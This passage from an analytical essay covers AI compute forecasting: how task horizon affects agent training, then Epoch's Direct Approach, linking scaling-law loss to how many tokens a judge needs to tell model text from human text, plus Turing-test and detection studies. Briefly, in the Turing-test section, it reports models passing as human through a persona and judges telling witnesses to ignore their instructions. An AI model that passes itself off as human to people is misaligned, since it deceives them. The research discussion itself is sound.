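In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how task length affects language-model agents. They built tasks with identical rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions a solution takes. For instance, they could lengthen a Sudoku task by leaving more cells empty. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short note on the paper, they mainly used Qwen3-1.7B, with a check on a 4-billion-parameter model.

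Increasing length alone made training severely unstable. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, describes performance on the longer puzzles improving for a while and then collapsing. The linear law assumes that a developer can compensate for a longer horizon by training on more data. If training collapses, more data of the same kind doesn't help, so there is no finite multiplier to put in the formula.

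Results from small models probably overstate how severe this is for the strongest ones. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a forty-step task in 67% of attempts, compared with 1.5% for an agent that gets 90% right. A stronger model can therefore learn easily from a task that a weaker one has almost no chance of learning from. Cotra's formula doesn't account for this, because it gives each problem a fixed H regardless of the model's current skill.

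Kim and colleagues stabilised training by letting the agent bundle several moves into one action and by dividing the goal into subgoals. The lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports better performance on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. The puzzles were no shorter than before, so the improvement came from changing how the agent learned and acted.

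Bundling may also help for reasons unrelated to horizon. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares robots that commit to several actions at once with robots that choose each action separately, using an earlier observation. The second group performed about as well without a shorter horizon. Those robots learned by imitation, so the result may not carry over to Sudoku.

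### How quickly the signal fades

Even an agent that often succeeds may be unable to tell which early steps mattered. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives a limit on how much anyone can learn about one step of a long process from final outcomes alone. Suppose the step can go well or badly, and Δ² measures how different the two resulting situations are. Each later step blurs the difference, so that at most a fraction η of it survives. For a step that comes d steps before the outcome, the number of outcomes needed is at least about:

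n = 1 / (η^d × Δ²)

With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to judge a step up to about 110 steps before the end. If η is 0.7, the limit is only 32 steps. At η = 0.9, a second million outcomes would add 6.6 steps to the limit, whereas under a linear law they would add 110.

Attempts from the same starting point tend to share mistakes, so running many of them helps less than running the same number of independent attempts. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, 500 attempts are about as useful as 5 independent ones.

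In the digit experiment, the training needed grew linearly because later rewards added noise while each action's own reward arrived at full strength. In Emadi's model, it grows exponentially because the signal itself fades. How much training a long real task needs depends on which of these it resembles. Emadi assumes that every step loses some information, which isn't always true. If a company enters a market with no customers, several years of competent management may do little to hide the mistake, so η would stay close to 1. The values 0.9 and 0.7 are illustrations, and there is no measured value of η for something like a year of scientific research.

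The limit also applies only to learning from final outcomes. If someone checks the work along the way, the signal has to last only until the next check. In the example with η = 0.9, a check every 110 steps would be enough, and a task twice as long would need about twice as many checks. With regular feedback, the training required therefore goes back to growing roughly in proportion to task length.

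A curriculum can have much the same effect without any checks. In the simplified model in *h1*, starting with short problems and gradually lengthening them stops the training needed from growing exponentially, and is equivalent to rewarding every correct step. The researchers also tested this by chaining school mathematics problems so that each answer fed into the next, and rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model only for the final answer. On longer chains, its accuracy was up to 2.9 times that of the models they compared it with.

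Developers now use this approach for research agents. In *Long-MDR* (2026), training starts with a small allowance of tool uses, such as web searches, which grows to 75 turns as the agent improves. The stated reason is that an unskilled agent with a large allowance mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that a fixed long horizon helped on a benchmark of tasks involving several apps but destabilised training on another benchmark. So the effect of horizon varies with the task, even for agents trained directly at full length.

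### Whether short training carries over to long tasks

If models could learn long tasks entirely from short ones, H would hardly matter. Kim and colleagues found some transfer of this kind, with agents trained on reduced horizons doing better on longer versions of the same tasks. In WisPaper's account, a model trained on Sudokus with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45. It struggled with puzzles that needed a technique it hadn't seen in training, so the skill that transferred was the ability to keep applying familiar techniques accurately.

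Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, got a less encouraging result. They trained models to find the shortest path between two points on a map. The models did well on new maps, but consistently failed when the paths were longer than those in training. The researchers found that reinforcement learning made training more stable but didn't extend this limit, and that extra computation when answering didn't remove it.

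An experiment by Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, may help explain why transfer sometimes fails. Their agents process tables of data in 4, 8 or 16 steps, choosing at each step between two possible operations. The agents learn from examples labelled with the correct action, so they don't have to work out which step caused a failure. The results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, out of 20 tasks at each length, were:

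| Training | Tables shown during the test | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None for this task | All | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-step tasks | All | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 4-step tasks | Only those needed next | not reported | 20 | 18 |
| Same length as the test | All | 20 | 20 | 17 |

Training on short tasks seems to have failed completely at 16 steps. But the same model completed 18 of 20 tasks when the prompt showed only the tables that the next operation needed. It had mostly learned what to do, and had trouble finding the relevant information among everything that earlier steps had produced. (Showing only the relevant tables also gives the model a hint about which operation is correct, so the 18 overstates what it could do alone.)

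The last row bears more directly on linearity. Nie and colleagues used 800 labelled actions for each task length, which made up 200 complete tasks at 4 steps but 50 at 16. That number of actions was nearly enough for the longer tasks. When one sample is a whole task, Cotra's formula implies that the number of complete tasks must stay the same, which would have required four times as many actions. The result fits her argument that imitating an expert shortens H, because each action comes with its own feedback. But the longer tasks had longer prompts, so the same number of actions took more compute.

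People who expect long horizons to require much more training can accept all of this. In their view, AI systems may soon do most short tasks well and still take much longer to learn to plan over months, because skill at short tasks doesn't automatically bring long-range planning. Rapid progress on short tasks is no evidence against this view, since both sides predict it. Transfer to much longer tasks with unexpectedly little extra training would be evidence against it, but it is hard to say how little would be unexpected, because biological anchors already assumes some transfer.

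They also argue indirectly from evolution. If good short-term skills were enough to produce a long-term planner, we might expect evolution to have turned mice or bees into planners. One reply is that evolution worked under different constraints. Another is that language models learn from far more varied data than any animal encounters, which may help them generalise. Neither reply settles how far models will generalise.

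Current agents provide some evidence for this view. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes models that solve very hard problems in one go but lose track of earlier decisions or stop half-way when a task lasts hours. The survey also distinguishes the length of a task from how much text a model can take in and from whether it keeps information between sessions. Some of these failures may therefore be memory problems, which better tools could fix without training on longer tasks.

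The successful transfers so far have also involved only small increases in task length. The Sudoku model transferred from puzzles with 20–30 empty cells to puzzles with 45, and the table-processing model from 4 steps to 16. The median of Cotra's long range, one year, is about a million times the median of her short range, 32 seconds.

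## How many tokens a judge needs to tell machine text from human text

The detection length in the Direct Approach describes how well a trained model's output passes for a person's, and it doesn't depend on how the model learns. K-performance (k) counts samples, which are moves in the chess example and tokens in writing.

A chess program's k depends on the judge. It is higher if the judge is a weak player than if she is a grandmaster, and lower still if the grandmaster can analyse the moves on a computer. Barnett and Besiroglu let the judge be as strong as the forecaster likes, with tools and unlimited time. k also depends on how sure the judge has to be, and their chart of k against compute is for a judge who must be 90% sure.

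A model's k rises with training compute. The forecaster has to guess the k that a transformative model would need, and the compute estimate is the amount of training compute that would raise a model's k to that level.

### A judge who knows both probabilities

Barnett and Besiroglu start with an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely the expert and the model each are to write any given token. At first, she considers them equally likely to have written the text. After each token, she multiplies the odds that the model wrote the text by the model's probability of writing that token divided by the expert's. She stops once the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction, which is 90% confidence. The statistician Abraham Wald analysed tests of this kind in 1945.

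In the yes-and-no text, people write each word equally often and the model writes "yes" 75% of the time. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the text is the model's by 1.5, and each "no" halves them. If a text starts with two yeses, a no and then six more yeses, the odds are 8.5 to 1 after eight tokens and 12.8 to 1 after nine, at which point the judge stops and decides that the model wrote the text.

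Logarithms make this easier, because the judge can then add up the evidence instead of multiplying it. With natural logarithms the unit of evidence is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A "yes" adds 0.405 nats in favour of the model and a "no" takes away 0.693. Three quarters of the model's tokens are "yes", so the average evidence per token of its text is:

0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693 ≈ 0.13 nats

This average is the KL divergence. Individual tokens move the log-odds up or down, and Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, describes the path of the log-odds as close to a random walk with a drift. The KL divergence is the speed of that drift.

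Odds of 9 to 1 are 2.20 nats. A judge who stops there is right nine times out of ten, so when she stops, the log-odds in favour of the correct answer are on average:

0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats

Wald proved that this average equals the average number of tokens multiplied by the average evidence per token. The ideal judge therefore needs about this much text:

tokens = 1.76 / KL

That comes to 13 tokens in the yes-and-no example. No other way of judging reaches the same confidence with less text on average. (Barnett and Besiroglu print one formula for human text and one for the model's text. The formula for one of the two cases has a stray minus sign, and anyone who uses it as printed will get a negative number of tokens.)

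For 99% confidence the constant is 4.5 instead of 1.76, so the judge needs about 2.6 times as much text.

### Where the formula is approximate

A model's loss is measured on human text, so the removable part of the loss is the average evidence per token when the judge reads human text. But k counts tokens that the model wrote, which can carry a different average amount of evidence. In the yes-and-no example, the average is 0.14 nats per token of human text and 0.13 nats per token of model text. Liu treats the two averages as equal once the model is close enough to the human.

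The formula also assumes that the judge stops exactly at the threshold. In the example, the threshold was 9 to 1, but the last token took her to 12.8 to 1. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, points out that she could overshoot by much more if a model's text is nearly perfect except for an occasional clear giveaway, like the badly drawn hands in some AI images.

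Suppose a model writes exactly like a person, except that one token in a thousand is an odd word that people almost never use. Each appearance of the word gives the judge 10 nats of evidence that the text is the model's. The removable loss is only about 0.001 nats per token, because on human text the model's only error is giving the odd word slightly too much probability. The formula therefore gives 1,760 tokens as the length the judge needs. The model's own text contains nine times as much evidence per token, which would reduce the length to 195 tokens. But the judge can't identify the model until the odd word appears, and on average she needs about 890 tokens. The formula understates the evidence per token and ignores the wait for the odd word. These errors partly cancel, leaving an estimate about twice the actual average.

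Wald's test also assumes that samples are independent, but each token depends on the tokens before it. Barnett and Besiroglu deal with this by assuming that language has stable long-run statistics, which is only roughly true.

### The slowdown factor

No human judge knows the probability of every token. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human updates in the same direction as the ideal judge but more slowly, by a constant slowdown factor S:

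log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(Bayes factor) / S

The Bayes factor is how many times likelier the text is if one writer produced it than if the other did. With S = 50, a human judge needs 50 tokens to move as far as the ideal judge moves in one, so her k is 50 times as high:

k = S × 1.76 / KL

Barnett and Besiroglu's chart confirms that k rises with S, as it should, since a worse judge needs more tokens to detect the same model. Soon after this equation, they write that k scales with the inverse of the slowdown factor. That makes sense only if "slowdown" there means 1/S, the number that multiplies the evidence, rather than S.

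The Direct Approach also offers a second model of the human judge, in which she notices only a fraction of the evidence. A single pixel might be enough for an ideal judge to recognise a machine-made picture, while a person looks for visible flaws. If the judge notices a fraction f of the evidence, she accumulates it at f times the ideal judge's rate on average, so S = 1/f. An S of 50 means that she notices 2% of the evidence.

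These two pictures describe quite different judges, though Barnett and Besiroglu treat them as interchangeable because the average update is the same. When a slowed-down judge with S = 50 says she is 90% sure, an ideal judge who had read the same text would have odds of 9⁵⁰ to 1, so the slowed-down judge would almost never be wrong. Sempere objects that such a judge could estimate her own slowdown and correct for it. An inattentive judge is right 90% of the time when she says she is 90% sure, and she can't make a similar correction because she doesn't know what she missed.

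This matters for the experiment that Barnett and Besiroglu propose for measuring S. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would earn rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. With practice, those rewards would teach slowed-down judges to stop much earlier. So the S that the experiment measured would mostly reflect evidence that people fail to notice, and the attending-fraction model seems the better way to think about it. (The choice hardly affects the formula. A slowed-down judge nearly always ends at the correct threshold, so her constant is 2.2 instead of 1.76.)

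Sempere suspects that human judges also misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way. Suppose a judge unknowingly did this with 49% of the evidence. Her log-odds would drift towards the right answer at a fiftieth of the ideal speed, as they would with S = 50. But if each token carries little evidence, she would need only about a third more text than the ideal judge to reach a verdict, and she would be right just 51% of the time. Multiplying the ideal judge's k by a constant therefore can't describe a judge like this.

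### From k to compute

The scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), the Chinchilla paper, connects the KL divergence to training compute. The reducible loss is the sum of two terms, A/N^α and B/D^β, which shrink as the number of parameters N and training tokens D grow. The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To double k, a developer has to halve the removable loss, and halving both of its terms takes the least compute. Halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so doubling k takes about 91 times as much compute.

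More generally, the compute needed grows as the power 1/α + 1/β of k, which is 6.5 for these exponents. Equivalently, the removable loss falls as compute to the power 0.154. Liu works out the constant:

removable loss = 1,070 / C^0.154

Here C is the compute in FLOP, and the loss is in nats per token. Combining this with the formula for k gives:

C ∝ (k / S)^6.5

The estimate depends on k and S only through their ratio, which is the number of tokens that an ideal judge would need. Doubling both leaves the estimate unchanged, but doubling S alone lowers it by a factor of about ninety, because the model then has to fool a worse judge.

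The confidence level has the same effect as S. If the judge must be 99% sure instead of 90%, every model's k becomes 2.6 times as high, and a model can reach the required k with about 450 times less compute. The stricter standard makes the test easier for the model to pass because the judge needs more evidence before she can say that a machine wrote the text.

### A worked example

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, the law gives:

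- parameter term: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.08 nats
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.16 nats
- removable loss: about 0.25 nats

An ideal judge needs about 7 tokens (1.76 / 0.25), or roughly five words, to identify Chinchilla's writing. A judge with S = 10 needs about 70 tokens, and one with S = 50 needs about 350, or 260 words.

The central values for a transformative model in Barnett and Besiroglu's forecast are a k of about 21,000 tokens and an S of about 53. An ideal judge would then need around 400 tokens, and the removable loss would have to be:

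53 × 1.76 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0044 nats

This is about 55 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Since 55^6.5 is about 2 × 10¹¹ and training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the requirement is roughly 10³⁵ FLOP.

If the developer splits that compute optimally between parameters and training tokens, the model has about 4 × 10¹⁵ parameters, more than ten times as many as the brain-based model in biological anchors. It trains on about 5 × 10¹⁸ tokens, over three million times as many as Chinchilla did.

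### How far to trust the constants

With an exponent of 6.5, small errors in the scaling law become large errors in compute, and some of the published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the points on a chart in the Chinchilla paper, and found that the published law didn't fit them.

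The published scaling law differs from the re-fitted one for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical training set of 10¹¹ tokens. Their fitting program also stopped too early because they averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. Members of the original team confirmed this. The re-fitted law recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, whereas the published law recommends about 70.

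The effect on the Direct Approach is large:

| Constants | α | β | Power of k | Chinchilla's removable loss, nats | FLOP for k = 21,000 and S = 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 1 × 10³⁵ |
| Published, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 6.5 | 0.23 | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| Re-fitted in 2024 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 5.6 | 0.16 | 3 × 10³² |

With the re-fitted constants, the requirement is about 400 times lower, and doubling k multiplies it by 49 instead of 91. The model would need about half as many parameters as before and 200 times fewer tokens.

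Later work supports the Chinchilla results where developers use them most. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compares three sets of figures for the original models' sizes. The figures differ by up to 15.2%, but the choice among them doesn't meaningfully change the fitted constants or the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

The Direct Approach needs the values of α and β as well as a reliable ratio of tokens to parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and they got similar results on a second collection of web text and on computer code. That implies only that α and β are about equal. If both were 0.34, compute would grow as k^5.9, and if both were 0.28, it would grow as k^7.1.

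The form of the law is also uncertain. In *Skaling* (2026), a rival formula generally has smaller errors than the plain Chinchilla form, both within and beyond the range of the fitted data. None of these tests covers anything close to the eleven orders of magnitude of compute between Chinchilla and 10³⁵ FLOP.

### Whether the leftover loss is really zero

The calculation of k also assumes that E, the constant term in the scaling law, is the entropy of the text. If so, a large enough model trained on enough data can get arbitrarily close to human writing, and k has no upper limit.

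A reader of Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* objected that E is only the lowest loss one architecture can reach with one training method and one kind of data. Barnett replied that E should equal the entropy for a flexible enough family of models. He agreed that real models would probably fall short of it, for instance because they can take in only so much text at once, but he didn't think this was devastating for the method.

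An error in E could be quite serious at the central values. If E is 0.01 nats higher than the true entropy, even a model with unlimited training leaves 0.01 nats of evidence in every token. An ideal judge then needs at most 176 tokens to identify the model, and a judge with S = 53 needs at most about 9,300, so no amount of compute would raise k to 21,000.

Nobody can measure E that precisely. As Sempere notes, the only way to estimate it seems to be fitting it together with the other constants. Besiroglu and colleagues' new fit raised the estimate from 1.69 to 1.82 nats, with a standard error of 0.03. That error alone is about seven times the removable loss that the forecast requires. So even a developer who had trained the model couldn't tell from its loss whether it had reached the target, and would have to test it on judges.

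Independent estimates of the entropy of English don't help much either. Liu collects several, from guessing games and file compression, and most are around 0.8 bits per character. Liu converts E to 0.54 bits per character and Chinchilla's total loss to about 0.62. A model's loss can't be lower than the entropy of the text it predicts, so the estimates around 0.8 must be too high or apply to different text.

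### How Epoch chose k

Barnett's post suggests setting k to the length of the most complex reasoning in a task. For scientific research, he takes this to be about the length of a paper, between 3,000 and 10,000 words, or roughly 4,000 to 13,000 tokens. He admits that research involves more than writing papers, but argues that if the papers are good and honest, whoever produced them must also have done the other steps properly.

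For the forecast, Barnett and Besiroglu asked members of Epoch's staff for their estimates and averaged them, using the arithmetic or geometric mean, whichever they thought more appropriate. The median of the resulting distribution is about 21,000 tokens, which is nearly four times the 5,600 tokens of an average paper and would fill about 32 pages.

It makes sense for k to exceed the length of a paper. Since k is an average, a judge would often identify a model with a k of 5,600 before finishing an average paper. In the chess example, too, the k of 250 moves is much longer than most games. But the size of this margin is a guess, and it greatly affects the estimate. With the published constants, lowering k from 21,000 to 5,600 reduces the requirement by a factor of about 5,000, to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is a bigger change than the one from re-fitting the scaling law.

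Barnett and Besiroglu suggest using games to help choose k. A forecaster could calculate the compute the method predicts for human-level play at noughts and crosses, chess or Go, and compare it with the compute used by the first programs to reach that level. This would show which values of k work for games. She would still have to decide how much longer the margin should be for research, where mistakes may take many pages to become visible.

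### How Epoch chose S

The slowdown factor, S, also came from a staff poll. The median was about 53, which corresponds to a judge who notices about 2% of the evidence in a text. Epoch AI calls S perhaps the most subjective of the parameters, because there were no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can tell a model's text from a person's.

Barnett also describes choosing S by estimating how long a text an existing model, Chinchilla, can write while reasoning coherently about 90% of the time. If Chinchilla can write a tweet this way but not a short blog post, S is at least 10 but less than 50 on his chart. With k = 21,000, an S of 10 would require about 6 × 10³⁹ FLOP, and an S of 50 would require about 2 × 10³⁵. Reasoning of this kind persuaded Barnett that 10⁴⁰ FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound, and his central estimate was between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵.

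This method checks whether the text makes sense instead of whether a judge can tell that a machine wrote it. But a judge might recognise a coherent blog post as a machine's from its style. Chinchilla's k would then be lower than the length over which its text stays coherent, so S would be lower too, and the compute requirement higher.

Liu estimates S from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after seeing about 30 to 50 tokens. By Liu's calculation, they gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. The scaling law gives about 0.14 nats per token for GPT-4, one of the models in the game, so S is between 5 and 14.

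This estimate is rough because the game used several models and Liu had a usable compute figure only for GPT-4. The players could also ask questions, which probably reveals more than reading a finished text does. But if S is 10 and k stays at 21,000, the model needs about 50,000 times as much compute as when S is 53.

Liu's forecast is nevertheless close to Barnett and Besiroglu's. It uses S = 10 and a typical paper of 4,000 words (under 5,000 tokens), and arrives at about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Both k and S are about a fifth of Epoch's central values, so their ratio is nearly the same. Liu calculates that this training run would cost about 200 years of world economic output at GPT-4's price per FLOP, and concludes that the first human-level AI won't simply be a larger GPT. This conclusion is compatible with the Direct Approach, whose estimate is an upper bound.

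### What the interactive model changed

Epoch AI's later interactive model kept the distributions for k and S. The paper and the tool describe the distribution for k with different percentiles, but both sets fit the same curve. The tool's description gives A as 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 406.4, so 306 may be a typo. If the calculation also uses 306, the requirement falls by a little more than half.

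In July 2023, Epoch AI began to adjust for the fact that the method gives an upper bound. The tool now multiplies the distance between each compute estimate and 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, so an estimate of 10³⁵ becomes about 10³². Epoch AI made this change because it thinks the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as AI continues to rely on the same general kind of model. It chose the fraction by judgement rather than deriving it from the theory of k.

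In the comments on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett wrote that he had similarly lowered the original estimate by a few orders of magnitude, which centred his distribution on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

Epoch AI's adjustment also makes the forecast less sensitive to k. With the published exponents, doubling k multiplies the upper bound by about 90 but the adjusted requirement by about 25.

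## What detection tests show about judges and competence

The Direct Approach makes two assumptions about judges that can be partly tested by experiments on how well people detect AI-generated text. The first is that a human judge needs a constant multiple of the text an ideal judge needs. Without this assumption, a forecaster can't calculate a human judge's k from a model's loss. The second is that a model can do an expert's work if its long texts pass for the expert's.

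### Measuring the slowdown factor

The word-by-word experiment that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed for measuring the slowdown factor, S, would also test whether S is constant. For each of several models, the experimenter would divide the amount of text the volunteers needed by the amount an ideal judge would need. Barnett and Besiroglu predict that the ratio will be the same for every model.

The forecast depends on S being constant because it applies one value to a future model whose removable loss is about 55 times smaller than Chinchilla's. If judges mostly notice crude mistakes, and these disappear first as models improve, S would rise and a model could pass for human with less compute than the forecast implies. If judges instead learn what to look for, S would fall and a model would need more compute.

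Liu points out that to follow an ideal judge through a text, the experimenter has to know how likely a person was to write each word, and a collection of human writing can't provide this for phrases that never appear in it. Barnett and Besiroglu need only the average evidence per token, but that depends on the entropy of human text. Chinchilla's removable loss is 0.25 nats per token under the published scaling law and 0.16 under the re-fitted one, so the same volunteers would appear to have an S over 50% higher under the published law.

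Liu would instead have people distinguish two language models, or one model with two settings for how often it picks unlikely words. The experimenter would then know exactly how likely each source was to produce a given text. But people may be better or worse at telling two models apart than at telling a model from a person, so the result might not apply to the second task.

Liu's own estimate of S, 5 to 14, is probably too low. It comes from two-minute chats in which players were right 60% to 70% of the time. Liu treats the log-odds of being right (0.85 nats at 70%) as the average evidence a player gained, which ignores the games where the evidence pointed the wrong way. If evidence comes in many small pieces, its total varies between games roughly along a bell curve whose variance is twice its mean. The average is then:

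evidence = 2z²

Here z is the number of standard deviations corresponding to the accuracy, such as 0.52 for 70%. This gives 0.13 to 0.55 nats per chat, and an S between about 8 and 55. That range includes Epoch's central value of 53, but it is too wide to show whether S is closer to 10 or to 50.

### Five-minute conversations

Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

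Some models received only a minimal instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly replies in fewer than five words. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time with the persona and 36% of the time without it. Training compute was the same in both cases, so a model's k can't depend on training compute alone.

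The 73% is also a problem for the slowdown factor. A judge who misses evidence, or gives it too little weight, should still be right at least half the time. These judges were right only 27% of the time, and did significantly worse than guessing in both groups of participants. They must have counted some of the evidence toward the wrong answer, as Sempere suspected human judges might. No positive value of S describes a judge like this, and more text of the same kind would make the judge more confident in the wrong answer.

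Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention. Judges picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time and GPT-4o, with the minimal instruction, 21% of the time. Some chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. GPT-4o is far more capable, so how often a machine fooled these judges was a poor guide to its ability.

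The judges' questions help explain this. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but they rarely tried either. They also did well when they treated a lack of knowledge as a sign that a witness was human, so a machine may have to appear less knowledgeable than it is to pass in this setting.

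Prompting also mattered in earlier tests. According to *Who are you?* (2026), GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with the best prompt Jones and Bergen found, while human participants passed in 66%.

A Finnish experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), is closer to the word-by-word design because judges gave several assessments during each game. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, since the model had to imitate a Finn in Finnish. Of 178 assessments across 36 games, 37% were correct, 39% were wrong and the rest were undecided. The final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

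If S were constant, accuracy should improve as a judge reads more. The final verdicts were hardly more accurate than the assessments as a whole, but 33 decided verdicts are too few to rule out a real improvement, since the true final accuracy could have been as high as two thirds.

### Frequent users reading articles

People who often write with AI are much better at detecting AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to judge whether a human or an AI wrote non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. For each of these, a model wrote a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. The judges got no training and never learned which answers were wrong.

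The first batch had 60 articles, and GPT-4o wrote the AI versions. Four people who never used language models, or never used them for writing, labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones. Five frequent users caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. One of these five had stood out in a pilot, and the researchers then recruited the other four, who had similar backgrounds. Those four also did well, so the result doesn't depend on one gifted reader.

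Over five batches, a majority vote of the frequent users misclassified only one of 300 articles. Those batches included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, articles that GPT-4o had written and then paraphrased, and o1-pro articles written to avoid the clues the judges had described. Paraphrasing didn't help the articles evade detection. Judges who correctly identified a paraphrased article mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations, compared with 70% for the original GPT-4o articles.

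Individual judges were less consistent. One caught 87% of the GPT-4o articles and all of the Claude articles, but only 17% of o1-pro's and none of those written to avoid detection. This judge had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author. The other four still caught at least 87% of the AI articles in those two batches. S therefore seems roughly stable across models for some judges but not others, which is a weak basis for assuming it stays constant over eleven orders of magnitude of compute.

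Untrained judges were also overconfident. The four who rarely used AI rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, nearly as high as the frequent users' 4.4. In the word-by-word experiment, judges like these would stop long before they were right 90% of the time. The experiment therefore needs its rewards for calibration, and enough practice for those rewards to work.

### What the results suggest about k

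The two studies seem to disagree about whether people can recognise AI text, but they differ in almost everything that affects k:

- Judges in the chats saw a few short messages, while readers of the articles had up to about 1,300 tokens.
- The persona told the model to hide its usual style. The article prompts mostly asked for an ordinary article, which is what a chat model's usual style suits.
- Frequent users knew which words and sentence patterns models overuse. Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from using chatbots often, but they asked about use in general, not about writing and editing with AI.

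Interaction should help a judge, because she can ask whatever she thinks will expose the machine. But most judges made small talk, so interaction may not have made up for how little text they had.

The formula for k converts these accuracies into rough lengths. A judge who compares two conversations gets evidence from both, so the average evidence per conversation is z² instead of 2z². Jones and Bergen give no word counts for the messages, so the chat estimates below assume that the machine wrote 60 tokens per game. The estimates would double if it wrote twice as much.

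| Judges | Writer | Judges right | Suggested k, tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat participants | GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 79% | 160 |
| Chat participants | ELIZA | 77% | 190 |
| Chat participants | GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 64% | 800 |
| Chat participants | GPT-4.5, persona | 27% | no finite value |
| Article readers who rarely use AI | GPT-4o | about 52% | too close to chance |
| Article readers who often write with AI | GPT-4o | 94% | at most 470 |

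These figures are rough. For GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt, sampling error alone gives a range of about 300 to 4,000 tokens. The estimates also assume that a longer text would keep providing evidence at the same rate. Still, nothing here suggests that these models' default writing has a k near 21,000 for an experienced judge.

The gap between the two groups of article readers matters more for the forecast. Even if the less experienced group's true accuracy was 59%, near the top of the range allowed by sampling error, the frequent users would still have drawn about 50 times as much evidence from each article. Compute depends on S to the power of 6.5, so switching groups changes the requirement by about eleven orders of magnitude if k stays at 21,000. Barnett and Besiroglu specify a trained expert, which suggests using the lower S and so the higher requirement.

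They also allow the judge to use tools. Pangram, the best commercial detector in Russell and colleagues' comparison, roughly matched the majority vote of the frequent users. General-purpose models are less reliable judges. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human dialogue from a pair 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%. For spoken conversations, *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports 73% accuracy for people but an average of 45% for nine AI judges. A forecaster who wants the strongest available judge would have to identify it separately for each kind of output.

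### Evidence that is unevenly spread

To calculate k from loss, Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as stationary and ergodic. Stationary means the probabilities are the same wherever a reader starts, and ergodic means one very long text has the same statistics as a large collection of texts. They acknowledge that real language has neither property, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back, but consider the assumption a useful approximation.

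Under these assumptions, the average loss represents the evidence in any long stretch of text. But some words provide far more evidence than others. Russell and colleagues found the name Emily or Sarah in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. A reader who knows this can learn more from one name than from several paragraphs, but only one of the five frequent users noticed the pattern.

Names are harmless, but the same unevenness can hide errors that ruin a paper. Suppose the argument of an average paper (5,600 tokens) depends on ten words like "increases" or "decreases". An expert gets each one right 99% of the time, while a model gets it right half the time. The expert gets all ten right in 90% of papers and the model in 0.1%. Each of these words adds this much to the model's loss:

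0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

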